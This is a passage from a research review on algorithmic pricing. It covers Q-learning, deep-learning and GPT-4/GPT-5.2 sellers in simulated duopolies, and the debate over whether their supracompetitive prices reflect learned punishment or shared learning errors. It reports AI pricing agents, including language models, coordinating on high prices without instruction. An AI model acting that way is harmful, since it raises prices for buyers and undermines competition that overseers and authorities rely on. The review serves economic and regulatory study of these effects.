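If they try the same price at the same time, each records 20 for the high price and 18 for the low one. If they try them in opposite order, each records 16 for the high price and 21 for the low one. Either way, the two sellers have identical records and calculate identical scores, so they choose the same price in the third period and every period after it. From then on, the high price always earns 20 and the low price always earns 18, and any early records of 16 and 21 matter less as new observations accumulate. Neither seller sees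 again what it would gain by undercutting alone. Hansen and colleagues prove that, without noise, the share of periods in which sellers like these charge the low price shrinks to zero.

When prices move together in the larger market, sellers also misjudge demand, as in the first section. Sales appear to follow 0.48 − 0.3p, which makes buyers seem only a third as sensitive to price as they are. A seller that relies on this estimate charges 0.80.

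When errors are large, one seller may get a lucky draw at some price while the other gets an unlucky one, so they start testing different prices at different times. Each then learns that a lower price earns more against whatever the rival charges.

Two more experiments support this account. In one, Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with a rule that picks a random price in 1 percent of periods and otherwise charges the price with the best average profit. Because each seller's random trials were independent of the other's, prices went to the Nash level regardless of the noise. In the other, one seller used UCB and its rival copied its price in real time, so the two prices had to move together. Prices then reached the monopoly level, again regardless of the noise.

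#### High prices without punishment

Hansen and colleagues call this algorithmic collusion, but neither seller rewards high prices or punishes cuts. Neither can see the other's price, so neither can retaliate. If one seller cut its price to 0.53 while the other stayed at 0.80, its profit would rise from 0.192 to 0.256. The high prices last only because neither algorithm learns that such a cut is profitable.

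These supracompetitive prices come from a shared mistake, and they call for a different remedy from the price wars in Klein's experiment. Klein's sellers needed information about their rival to collude, whereas here a little independent experimentation, or an algorithm that takes the rival's price into account, should expose the error.

It is less clear how easily the effect arises outside the laboratory. It also appeared in a logit market and with another algorithm that scores prices in a similar way. But the logit market was similar to the baseline of Calvano and colleagues, with almost the same ratio of quality minus cost to μ (4.1). The proof requires two sellers with the same algorithm, the same payoffs and simultaneous moves, and Hansen and colleagues leave open what happens when firms reprice at different times or demand shifts. Klein is also sceptical, noting that a similar result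 for quantity-setting sellers no longer held after minor changes in the payoffs.

Hansen and colleagues looked for traces of the mechanism in price records for 830 products on Amazon, comparing the two most prominent sellers of each. For many products the two prices were almost unrelated, and for many others they moved almost perfectly together. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by how evenly new reviews arrived, the two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to those of other sellers, though only the difference in price levels was statistically significant. The records don't include costs, sales or which sellers used algorithms, so common cost changes or simple price matching could have produced the same pattern.

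## Q-learning in the logit duopoly and the dispute over collusion

Researchers disagree about whether Q-learning sellers in the logit market keep prices high through price wars, as Klein's sellers did, or through a shared mistake, as those of Hansen and colleagues did. Most of the argument concerns one experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020.

### The experiment

Two Q-learning sellers compete in the standard logit market, where the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each chooses among 15 prices, remembers both prices from the previous period and has a discount factor of 0.95. Each entry in a seller's Q-table starts as the long-run profit the seller would earn from a price if the rival always priced at random. This is a reasonable first guess because both sellers begin by exploring.

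To test how much the result depends on the settings, Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 exploration speeds, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. Random choices alone visit each cell of the table about four times with the briefest exploration and about 450 times with the longest. Nearly all sessions met the stopping rule of 100,000 periods without change. This took an average of 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the parameter grid, and between about 400,000 and several million elsewhere on it.

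Average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across the whole grid. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), a replication that translates the original Fortran code into Python, found the same range.

For closer study, Calvano and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.15 and chose fairly long exploration, with about 20 random visits per cell. Profit gain averaged 85 percent. Both prices stopped moving in 64 percent of sessions, though the two sellers charged the same price in fewer than half of these. Another 24 percent ended in a two-period cycle, possibly because the price the sellers were approaching was not on the grid. The remaining 12 percent ended in longer cycles, with a lower profit gain of 79 percent.

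### The forced price cut

To find out why neither seller undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of sellers whose strategies had settled, forced one to cut its price for one period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again.

Suppose both sellers have settled at 1.78, the most common shared price. After one seller is forced to make a small cut to 1.74, both charge about 1.55 in the next period. After a deep cut to 1.43, the rival again charges about 1.55, and the seller that made the cut raises its price to roughly the same level. Both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller that made the cut loses 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average. Across all sessions, the most tempting one-period cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

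The retaliation is fairly mild. A seller that cared only about current profit and expected its rival's price to stay the same would respond to a price of 1.74 by charging about 1.59, and to 1.43 by charging about 1.46. The learned response is therefore slightly harsher than ordinary competition after a small cut and much gentler after a deep one. Dorner's stricter standard requires punishment to cost the punisher money, so only the response to small cuts would meet it, and only narrowly.

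Calvano and colleagues give two further reasons for calling the response to a price cut punishment. After a small cut, both sellers drop their prices below the reduced price, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. Punishment was also harsher in the learning settings that produced higher profit gains (correlation 0.76).

None of the sellers learned grim trigger. They explored at random so often that one of them would soon have set off a price war that neither could end, so a strategy has to be forgiving to survive the learning phase.

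### Changing the market and the sellers

If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, sellers that cannot punish should price competitively. When sellers had no memory of past prices, their profit gain was only slightly above the 12 percent that rounding the Nash price up to the next grid point would produce. Sellers with memory also became more competitive as they cared less about the future, and their profit gain fell to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35. It rose slightly at even lower values, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that a very low discount factor makes the Q-table change too quickly for good learning.

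The next table shows what happened when they changed other features of the market.

| Change to the baseline | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost halved | 76% |
| Random demand, smaller shocks | 80% |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| 100 prices instead of 15 | 70% |

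Some of these declines occur because both learning and collusion become harder. With four sellers, each seller's Q-table has more than 750,000 cells, compared with 3,375 with two sellers, while the amount of exploration stays the same. With three sellers, longer exploration and a lower learning rate raised profit gain from 64 to about 75 percent.

When their costs differed, the sellers still coordinated, but not on the prices that maximise joint profit. Those prices would give the low-cost seller more of the market and leave the other with little. The learned prices favoured the high-cost seller, whose profit rose proportionally more than its rival's.

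Random entry and exit weakened the threat of punishment the most. Fewer than 10 percent of sessions reached an equilibrium, punishments were mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizable fraction of cases, but profits remained far above the competitive level. Deterrence therefore does not seem to explain all of the high prices, even in Calvano and colleagues' own data.

The 70 percent for 100 prices looks inconsistent with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, whose sellers had a price gain of only 24 percent on a grid of that size. That gain corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is almost exactly the best reply to a rival that prices at random, and nearly every pair ended there. Two million periods were probably enough for the sellers to learn how to price against a rival that was still exploring, but not enough to learn much else. Calvano and colleagues instead let their sellers continue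 until the strategies were stable.

#### New partners

Calvano and colleagues also took sellers that had settled and paired them with partners from other sessions. They switched off exploration but let the sellers keep updating their tables. Profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent and then recovered quickly, though not completely. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken, and switching exploration back on restored the profit gain in full.

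Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test without further learning, to see how well a seller's training carries over to a new partner. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and froze their tables. Price gain was 0.669 within the original pairs and 0.134 across 2,000 new pairings. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so a mismatch between their usual prices cannot explain the drop, and the sellers had learned to keep prices high with one particular partner.

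### From punishment to collusion

Calvano and colleagues conclude from these results that the sellers collude in the strict sense. Critics have challenged each of the argument's four premises.

#### Sellers price competitively when collusion is impossible

The tests without memory and with low discount factors support this premise. However, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices among Q-learning sellers that could not react to past prices, and among sellers whose algorithms counted only current profit. If such sellers can fail to learn the competitive price, high prices among sellers with memory and high discount factors might result from the same failure.

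Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), which calls high prices "genuine" collusion if punishment sustains them and "spurious" if the algorithms merely overlook profitable price cuts. They traced the difference to how the sellers explore. In Asker and colleagues' work, sellers start with estimates that are far too high. Each price a seller tries does worse than estimated, so the seller switches to another without ever choosing at random.

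The reply compares random exploration with inflated starting estimates in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who will pay up to 2. Sellers without memory that explored at random almost always ended at 1.07, the lowest price on the grid above cost. With inflated starting estimates, their prices stayed well above that. Sellers with memory showed the same contrast when the discount factor was close to zero. This is a good defence of the 2020 experiment, which used random exploration, but it also means the premise depends on how the programmer sets up the algorithm.

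#### A price cut brings retaliation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the response to a forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of their 1,024 pairs, and in 98 percent of pairs both sellers returned to their earlier behavior. When they instead forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, before both returned to their usual prices. Epivent and Lambin had already found that price increases, like price cuts, set off price wars in this market.

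The return to high prices is less informative than it looks. Once the tables stop changing, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices leads to one particular next pair, so prices must eventually settle at one pair or repeat a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same final pair or cycle. Prices in those cases would therefore recover from a disturbance whatever its cause. Even sellers with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for trained sellers.

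The defenders answer that grim trigger also punishes price increases, so the response to price increases is compatible with genuine collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a trigger strategy may react to any departure. But the defenders also call it puzzling that sellers would learn by trial and error to punish a rival for raising its price. The test with price increases therefore does not rule out a punishment strategy, but it makes the response to price cuts weaker evidence for one.

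#### Retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable

The two sides agree about the one-period price cut, which was unprofitable in 92 percent of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs. On average, the cut brought an immediate gain of 0.035 and later losses worth 0.208. A seller could do better with a longer plan, such as undercutting, choosing its next prices to bring its partner's price back up, and undercutting again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan against each partner's frozen table and found the average gain of 17.5 percent mentioned in the first section. Both sellers were already playing their best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

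Calvano and colleagues had reported that both sellers played a best response in about half of their sessions, and that the average seller earned only 0.2 percent less than the best possible profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret these figures as results of a single-step test, in which a seller changes one price and then returns to its old strategy. A seller can pass this test at its usual prices and still gain from a longer plan, because its old strategy works badly once prices have moved elsewhere. Calvano and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, since the average shortfall over all 225 states was 1.8 percent. Avoiding an error of this size in many successive periods could add up to a large gain.

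The two experiments also trained their sellers differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped most of their sessions after two million periods, whether or not the strategies were stable. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan was only 10.4 percent. This suggests that incomplete training accounts for part of the 17.5 percent gain, though five pairs is a small sample.

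No simple learning algorithm would find such a plan, because calculating it requires knowing the rival's whole table, and a rival that was still learning might change its behaviour before the plan became profitable. But Calvano and colleagues themselves argued that firms would soon drop software that fell far short of maximising profit. A firm that studied its rival closely for long enough might achieve part of the plan's gain, so the threat would deter a simple price cut but not necessarily a well-planned one.

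#### The threat is what keeps prices high

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that an unprofitable price cut does not imply a collusive equilibrium. The 2022 working-paper version of *Artificial Collusion* (journal version 2026) gives a counterexample that allows only the Nash and monopoly prices.

Two pricing strategies can appear to punish a price cut successfully without being an equilibrium. Sellers A and B both charge the monopoly price until the experimenter forces A to cut. In the next period both charge the Nash price, and then both return to the monopoly price. A gains 0.030 from the cut and loses 0.115 in the following period. But A's strategy is to keep charging the monopoly price if B alone undercuts, so B could undercut in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338.

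Forcing B to cut its price would have revealed this. Pairs of exactly this kind cannot have been common in the original experiment, because the forced cut would have been profitable for one seller in each pair, and such cuts were profitable in fewer than 5 percent of cases. The counterexample still shows that an experimenter must test both sellers, and more than one type of deviation, before calling their strategies an equilibrium.

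With two prices there are only 256 pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could check them all. They found two collusive equilibria. One is grim trigger. In the other, known as win-stay, lose-shift, a seller charges the monopoly price if both charged the same price last period and the Nash price otherwise. Of their 1,000 simulations, about 41 percent ended in win-stay, lose-shift and 2 percent in grim trigger, while 53 percent ended in no equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria. Much longer exploration raised the share of simulations ending in collusive equilibria only to about 55 percent.

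Den Boer and colleagues do not claim that these shares carry over to 15 prices, where there are far too many strategies to list. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the threat more directly by pairing each of their 2,048 frozen sellers with a rival that played grim trigger and began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77 percent of the sellers had undercut the rival and set off a permanent price war. The sellers evidently had no general rule for avoiding punishment. But a frozen seller cannot learn that its new rival never returns to cooperation, so this test is weaker evidence on whether its original partner's threats had restrained it during training.

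### Would firms use these algorithms?

Another objection is that even if the learned strategies are collusive, the collusion emerges only after hundreds of thousands of periods, when it is worth almost nothing to a seller. With a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after the first 165 periods together add less than 0.1 percent to the value of a seller's profit stream. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that a seller in the original experiment chooses prices at random in more than 164 of those 165 periods.

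The sellers earn more than the Nash profit in those early periods, but only because of the price grid. Sellers who pick prices at random from this grid charge 1.70 on average and earn 0.280 per period, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price. If the grid were centred on the Nash price, they would earn 22 percent less than at the Nash price.

A discount factor of 0.95 is very low for software that reprices often. For a firm that changes its price daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent, the factor is about 0.9999. That extends the relevant horizon to about 84,500 periods, only a tenth of the 850,000 that learning typically took. Raising the factor further doesn't solve the problem, because Q-learning works poorly when the factor is close to 1. In the two-price market, the collusive equilibria disappeared as the factor approached 1.

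Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms learn slowly. Even with a new price every five minutes, 850,000 periods would take about eight years. They point out that profits begin to rise long before the strategies settle, that firms could train their software in a simulated market before using it, and that other algorithms learn faster. But when they paired trained algorithms with new partners, the algorithms lost most of their coordination and took many thousands of periods to rebuild it, which weakens the case for advance training. Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm cannot discover its customers' preferences in a simulation.

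#### The same software on both sides

In the experiment, both sellers use the same algorithm, start at the same time, and have identical price grids, learning rates and exploration schedules. Setting their starting tables also requires knowledge of profits that a real firm would not have in advance. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

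Den Boer and colleagues also ask why a firm would choose Q-learning. They tested it against Exp3, a well-known method that charges a price more often the better that price has performed, without tracking the rival's prices. The table shows each firm's discounted profit at a discount factor of 0.9999, scaled so that 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
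|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, but both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. Choosing between the algorithms is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma. Sellers that always priced at random would score about 0.50 on this grid, so the score of 0.49 is no sign of collusion. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two algorithms performed about equally well because neither had time to learn.

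In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) lets two owners of Q-learning programs without memory independently choose how much their programs explore. In every equilibrium, both earn more than the one-shot Nash profit. Conjeaud calls this collusive, although it involves no punishment. In simulations, the owners tended to choose more exploration than was best for them jointly, because a seller that explores more can take advantage of a slower rival. This lowered profits, but they stayed above the Nash level. Firms therefore need not agree on exploration rates to earn more than the Nash profit, though the result assumes that both use Q-learning and judge it by its long-run average profit.

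### How learning errors can keep prices high

If punishment does not keep prices high, something else must stop the sellers from learning that undercutting is profitable. Banchio and Mantegazza show how this can happen in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Their example is an investment game, but its payoffs also fit two sellers that each choose a high or a low price. The table gives a seller's profit.

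| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Seller charges low | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The low price always earns 0.2 more than the high price. The sellers have no memory of past prices, so each seller's Q-table has two entries, one per price. The learning rate is 0.05, the discount factor is 0.9, and each seller chooses at random in 10 percent of periods.

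Suppose both sellers have preferred the high price for a long time. Each charges it in 95 percent of periods, since half of the random choices also land on it. The high price then earns an average of 0.95 × 3.6 + 0.05 × 1.8 = 3.51, and its entry settles near 3.51/(1 − 0.9) = 35.1. An occasional try at the low price usually earns 3.8, so the entry for the low price rises slowly and eventually overtakes the other, for example by reaching 35.2. Because the sellers have had similar experiences, both switch to the low price at about the same time.

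Now the low price earns only 2. After one period its entry is

0.95 × 35.2 + 0.05 × (2 + 0.9 × 35.2) = 35.12,

and after another it is 35.05. That is below 35.1, so both sellers go back to the high price. The entry for the high price did not change during the price war, because neither seller charged it. It still reflects the profit from a time when the rival's price was high too. Each seller therefore compares the high price against a cooperative rival with the low price against a competitive one, and wrongly concludes that the high price is better.

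According to Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas, the sellers in this example would prefer the high price about 99 percent of the time. The error can persist only if exploration is limited. When the four payoffs are written as 2g, g, 2 + g and 2, the limit is

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

In the example g is 1.8, and sellers that choose at random in more than two-thirds of periods always learn to prefer the low price. If they choose at random less often, the outcome depends on their starting estimates. When g is 1.2, which makes charging the high price together less rewarding, the threshold falls from two-thirds to 18 percent.

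#### When a high price becomes permanent

These sellers keep switching between prices. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that Q-learning sellers with one period of memory can instead settle permanently on a high price. The sellers in this paper explore for a fixed number of periods, choosing prices with higher estimates more often, and then always charge the price with the highest estimate.

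Two conditions on the Q-tables at the end of exploration are enough. First, the high price must have the highest estimate both in the sellers' current situation and in the situation where they all charged the high price last period. Second, in that last situation, the estimate for any other price must not exceed the true value of charging the high price forever.

In the small linear market from the first section, with a discount factor of 0.9, each seller earns a discounted total of 200 if both charge 5 forever. Suppose each seller's table lists 196 for charging 5 again and 190 for cutting to 4. Both keep charging 5, so the 196 rises towards 200, but the 190 never changes because neither seller tries the lower price again. If the rival would keep charging 5 regardless of what the seller did, cutting to 4 for good would be worth 210, but the seller has no way of finding this out.

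Chica and colleagues also prove that sellers can reach these conditions with positive probability, even when every entry in their Q-tables starts at zero. The proof follows a single path on which all sellers choose the high price by chance in every period of exploration, so it does not show that the outcome is common. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance during exploration can lead to either outcome. Some Q-tables that meet the conditions also contain real punishment strategies, including grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if sellers are patient enough.

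#### Do learning errors explain the logit results?

Banchio and Mantegazza's mechanism cannot fully explain the 2020 experiment. It does not require memory, yet Calvano and colleagues' sellers without memory ended close to the Nash price. The defenders also point out that these sellers explored widely and did not start with inflated estimates, two conditions under which the mechanism tends to disappear.

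The mechanism described by Chica and colleagues is harder to rule out. About 20 random visits per cell reduced the weight of a starting estimate to roughly 3 percent. But most of those visits happened while the rival was also exploring, so a seller may have learned how undercutting works against a rival that often prices at random, rather than against one that has settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a similar explanation for why their sellers missed profitable plans. As exploration fades, the sellers visit fewer situations, and their estimates for the rest go out of date.

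Punishment and learning errors may also each matter in different conditions. In a simulated securities market, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that strategies that punish in response to price movements kept profits high when random trading was limited and many investors paid little attention to information. In other conditions, a bias in learning kept profits high.

### What both sides accept

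Both sides accept that Q-learning sellers reach high prices in this market, and that high prices alone would not prove collusion. They also agree that a rival usually responds to a one-period price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable, and that the original algorithm learns too slowly to be used as it stands. Calvano and colleagues report that their sellers very rarely play a best response in every possible situation, as the strictest definition of equilibrium requires. Den Boer and colleagues leave open the possibility that many of the 15-price sessions ended in collusive strategies.

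The two sides draw different lessons for competition authorities. Calvano and colleagues think the results should "ring an alarm bell", and suggest that authorities obtain suspect pricing software and test it in a simulation of the industry. Den Boer and colleagues see no reason yet for particular suspicion, except of software that firms use to carry out a cartel agreement or that they program with collusive intent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso still consider the high prices harmful, but expect that breaking up established pairings, for example through the entry of a new seller or by retraining the software, would disrupt those prices. Calvano and colleagues' test with new partners suggests that the disruption would be temporary if the algorithms continued to learn.

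## Newer learning algorithms and language models in the logit duopoly

The standard logit market lets researchers keep demand fixed and change only the seller. The Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price 1.925 whether a Q-table, a neural network or a language model sets the prices. Any difference in profit gain must come from the algorithm or from its settings, such as how long it explores and which prices it may charge.

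### Deep Q-networks and the number of sellers

Q-learning is slow partly because each period's experience changes only one cell of the table. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights. The network takes last period's prices as input and returns an estimated long-run profit for each price the seller could charge. Adjusting the weights after one observation also changes the estimates for similar situations. The method also scales better to more sellers. With five sellers choosing among 15 prices, each Q-table would need more than 11 million cells, while a network needs only five inputs.

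Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2024), in *Deep Q-learning of prices in oligopolies*, trained deep Q-learning sellers for 500,000 periods in the standard market. Pairs reached an average profit gain of 96 percent, compared with 85 percent for Q-learning, and prices usually settled after about 80,000 periods instead of 850,000. Part of this difference in speed comes from the settings, because exploration faded 15 times as fast as in the main analysis by Calvano and colleagues. Their count of 850,000 also includes the 100,000 unchanged periods that their stopping rule requires.

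With three sellers, profit gain was still close to 100 percent. With four, about 20 percent of runs ended near the Nash price, about 10 percent ended near the monopoly price, and the rest were spread widely in between. With five, most runs ended near the Nash price, and average profit gain stayed below 20 percent at every learning rate and exploration speed that Dawid and colleagues tried. With Q-learning, the decline from two to four sellers was more gradual.

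In the duopoly, prices rose between periods 40,000 and 80,000, as the share of random choices fell from 9 percent to under 1 percent. Each seller copied its rival's increases after a short delay instead of choosing the most profitable reply. The paper's main text reports no forced price cuts, so it's unclear whether these sellers would punish one. Copying a rival's increases is consistent with both collusion and the linked learning errors described in the previous section.

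### Actor-critic sellers

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested for punishment. The sellers use soft actor-critic, a method with two neural networks. The critic estimates the long-run value of each price given last period's prices. The actor sets the mean and spread of the distribution from which the seller draws its next price. Training moves the actor towards prices with high estimated values, while a constraint keeps some randomness in its choices. The seller can therefore explore more in situations where the best price is uncertain.

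These sellers may charge any price between 1.428 and 1.970, so they need no price grid. They also maximise average profit per period, so they need no discount factor and avoid the trouble Q-learning has when that factor is close to 1.

After 50,000 periods, profit gain ranged from 10 to 60 percent across 100 runs, with a mean of about 30 percent. Two sellers picking prices at random from the same range would have a higher profit gain than this mean, 40 percent by Frick's figure and about 50 percent by the calculation in the previous section.

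To test for punishment, Frick switched off learning and randomness and forced one seller to cut its price to its best one-period reply. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. (The abstract gives this as 36 percent of simulations, but the calculation counts each seller's deviation separately.) In those cases, the rival cut its price for one period, and both prices then rose back gradually. When the seller repeated its cut for five periods, 83 percent of the unprofitable cuts remained unprofitable.

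The 36 percent share is weaker evidence of learned collusion than it seems, because the share was already 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level. A seller near the Nash price gains almost nothing from a price cut, whether or not its rival would punish it. The share fell to 29 percent at 30,000 periods, as prices rose, and then recovered, but the confidence intervals for 29 and 36 percent overlap.

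Frick also points out that most profitable deviations gained very little, which low prices alone could explain. At the average profit gain, two sellers with equal prices charge about 1.56, and the most profitable price cut from there adds only 0.9 percent to one period's profit even if the rival never reacts. The runs with the highest prices are therefore the most informative, and about one in ten had a profit gain above 50 percent.

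Learning also remains slow for practical use, since 50,000 hourly price changes take almost six years. Three sellers reached a profit gain of about 25 percent in a similar time. With four sellers, profit gains were lower and punishment took about 100,000 periods to appear.

Another modern method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), was much faster. In Frick's market it passed a profit gain of 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, but the sellers using it charged high prices whatever the rival did. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, report instead that PPO moved towards the Nash price, with both identical and differentiated products. The results presumably differ because the two studies used different settings.

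### Algorithms that provably return to the Nash price

Nisan and Zerah prove that two sellers using algorithms from a large class they call "domination-avoiding" end up near the Nash price in any symmetric logit duopoly. For these algorithms, that result can be established without simulation.

In the long run, a domination-avoiding algorithm rarely charges a price when one particular alternative would almost always have earned more. For example, if 1.80 would have earned more than 1.90 against the rival's actual prices in 99 percent of periods so far, the algorithm must almost stop charging 1.90. Formally, a price is δ-dominated if one particular alternative would have earned more in all but a share δ of past periods. An algorithm is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that it charges δ-dominated prices in at most a share ε of periods in the long run, whatever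 its rival does.

The proof begins with the prices that each seller keeps charging in a lasting share of periods. Suppose an alternative earns more than some price p against every price that the rival keeps charging. Then p can do better only in the vanishing share of periods when the rival charges something else. So p becomes δ-dominated, however small δ is, and the seller gives it up. Once both sellers have given up some prices, other prices may earn less than an alternative against every price that remains, and the sellers give those up too.

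In a logit market, this process removes every price more than two grid steps from the Nash price, working inwards from both ends of the grid. If the rival charges 1.970, the highest price on the standard 15-price grid, a seller earns 0.336 by matching it and 0.356 by charging the next price down, 1.931. Nisan and Zerah show that if a price cut raises a seller's profit against a rival charging the same price, it also does so against any rival charging less. Both sellers therefore drop 1.970, and the same comparison then removes 1.931, which is now the highest price. A similar argument removes prices that are too low.

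On this grid, the process leaves only the prices 1.466 and 1.505, one on each side of the Nash price, although the general bound would allow four.

#### Which algorithms qualify

The class of domination-avoiding algorithms includes fictitious play, in which a seller chooses its best reply to the rival's past mix of prices, and Exp3, which den Boer and colleagues compared with Q-learning. Exp3 stays in the class even if the seller adds memory by running a separate copy for each pair of previous prices. Q-learning is not in the class because it counts future profit as well as current profit.

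An algorithm has no external regret if, in the long run, it earns at least as much as any single fixed price would have earned. Nisan and Zerah prove that sellers using such algorithms can still keep prices arbitrarily high. Their example has no outside good, no costs and μ = 1, so the Nash price is 2 and each seller earns 1 when both charge it.

Suppose both sellers charge 3 in ten periods out of eleven and 30 in the other. Each earns 2.73 per period on average. The best fixed price against this pattern, about 26.75, would earn only 2.34, so neither seller has external regret. But each would have earned more by charging 2.56 whenever it charged 3. Having no internal regret is a stricter guarantee. Any algorithm that meets it must correct such mistakes and is domination-avoiding.

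#### What the theorem leaves open

Nisan and Zerah regard foresight as the main way to escape the result, but algorithms without foresight can escape it too. The UCB sellers in Hansen and colleagues' study ignored the future and still passed up profitable price cuts, so UCB cannot be domination-avoiding.

The theorem also holds only if both sellers use algorithms from the class and the market stays the same, and it doesn't limit how long prices take to settle. In a market where the cheaper seller gets all the buyers, Bichler and colleagues found that pairs of algorithms learning only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods to settle near the competitive price. Buyers could pay high prices for a long time before then.

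### A learner facing a simple rule

Many online sellers use fixed rules, such as always undercutting the cheapest rival, instead of software that learns. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) finds that a seller facing a learning rival often earns more with a simple rule than by learning too. When both sellers learn, each one's experiments disturb the other's estimates, and the pair gets stuck at intermediate prices. A fixed rule gives the learner a stable environment, so it can discover that keeping its price high is profitable.

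When the products are close substitutes, the two sellers instead fall into Edgeworth cycles like those of Klein's sellers. With up to five sellers, simple rules could raise prices in markets where learners alone usually failed to collude. A market with five sellers may therefore be less safe than the deep Q-network results suggest if some of the sellers follow such rules. The abstract does not name a demand model, so these findings may not carry over directly to the logit market.

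Wang and colleagues also derive conditions under which one firm chooses a learning algorithm and the other a rule. Experiments that give both sellers the same software would miss that combination.

### Language models as sellers

A language model does not need to train in the market because it has already learned from a large amount of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 periods in the standard logit market. In each period, each copy received its production cost, the plans it had written in the previous period, and up to 100 periods of data on prices and its own sales and profits. It then wrote new plans and set a price. It was not given the demand formula or the information that its rival was a computer.

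Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both asked for the highest long-run profit. The "profit prompt" added that the model should not take actions "which undermine profitability". The "undercutting prompt" encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices. The undercutting prompt produced an average price of 1.689 over the last 50 periods, a price gain of 0.48, and a profit gain of 0.55. The profit prompt produced significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. When the two sellers had different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

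The language models could also choose from a wider range of prices than the learning algorithms. The prompt discouraged only prices above about 4.50, or 2.34 times the monopoly price. A narrow price range therefore cannot explain the result, as it might for learning algorithms confined to prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

#### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues use "collusion" for high prices that algorithms reach without human design, whether or not punishment sustains them. They still looked for signs of punishment, first in the models' written plans. They went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the model's next price by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the distance from the Nash to the monopoly price. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore affect prices,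 but only 239 of their roughly 88,000 sentences contained "price war" or "pricing war".

Fish and colleagues also used a regression to measure how a seller's price responded to its rival's previous price. With the profit prompt, a seller lowered its price by about 0.01 after its rival cut by 0.10. With the undercutting prompt, it lowered its price by about 0.002. They interpret these responses as consistent with rewards and punishments. But a seller that cared only about current profit would lower its price by about 0.04 after the same cut. Even if the rival's cut lasted, the estimates for the profit prompt imply that the seller would eventually lower its price by only about 0.02. The sellers reacted less than ordinary competitors would, so the regression is weak evidence of punishment.

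A further prompt included the statement that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685, and price wars even appeared more often in the models' output. Advice about discounting evidently does not have the same effect as a lower discount factor in Q-learning.

#### Newer models and other prompts

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a later model that reasons at length before answering. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, which correspond to price gains of 0.70 and 0.55. The average profit gain was only 0.43. A few runs with prices above the monopoly level could explain the difference, since they would raise the average price but lower profit.

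The next table compares pairs of sellers in the standard market. For language models, the number of periods excludes their training before they entered the market.

| Sellers | Periods | Average profit gain | Forced cuts that did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | about 850,000 | 85% | over 95% |
| Deep Q-networks (Dawid and colleagues) | about 80,000 | 96% | not reported |
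| Soft actor-critic (Frick) | 50,000 | about 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt (Fish and colleagues) | 300 | 55% | not reported |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt (Fish and colleagues) | 300 | 43% | not reported |

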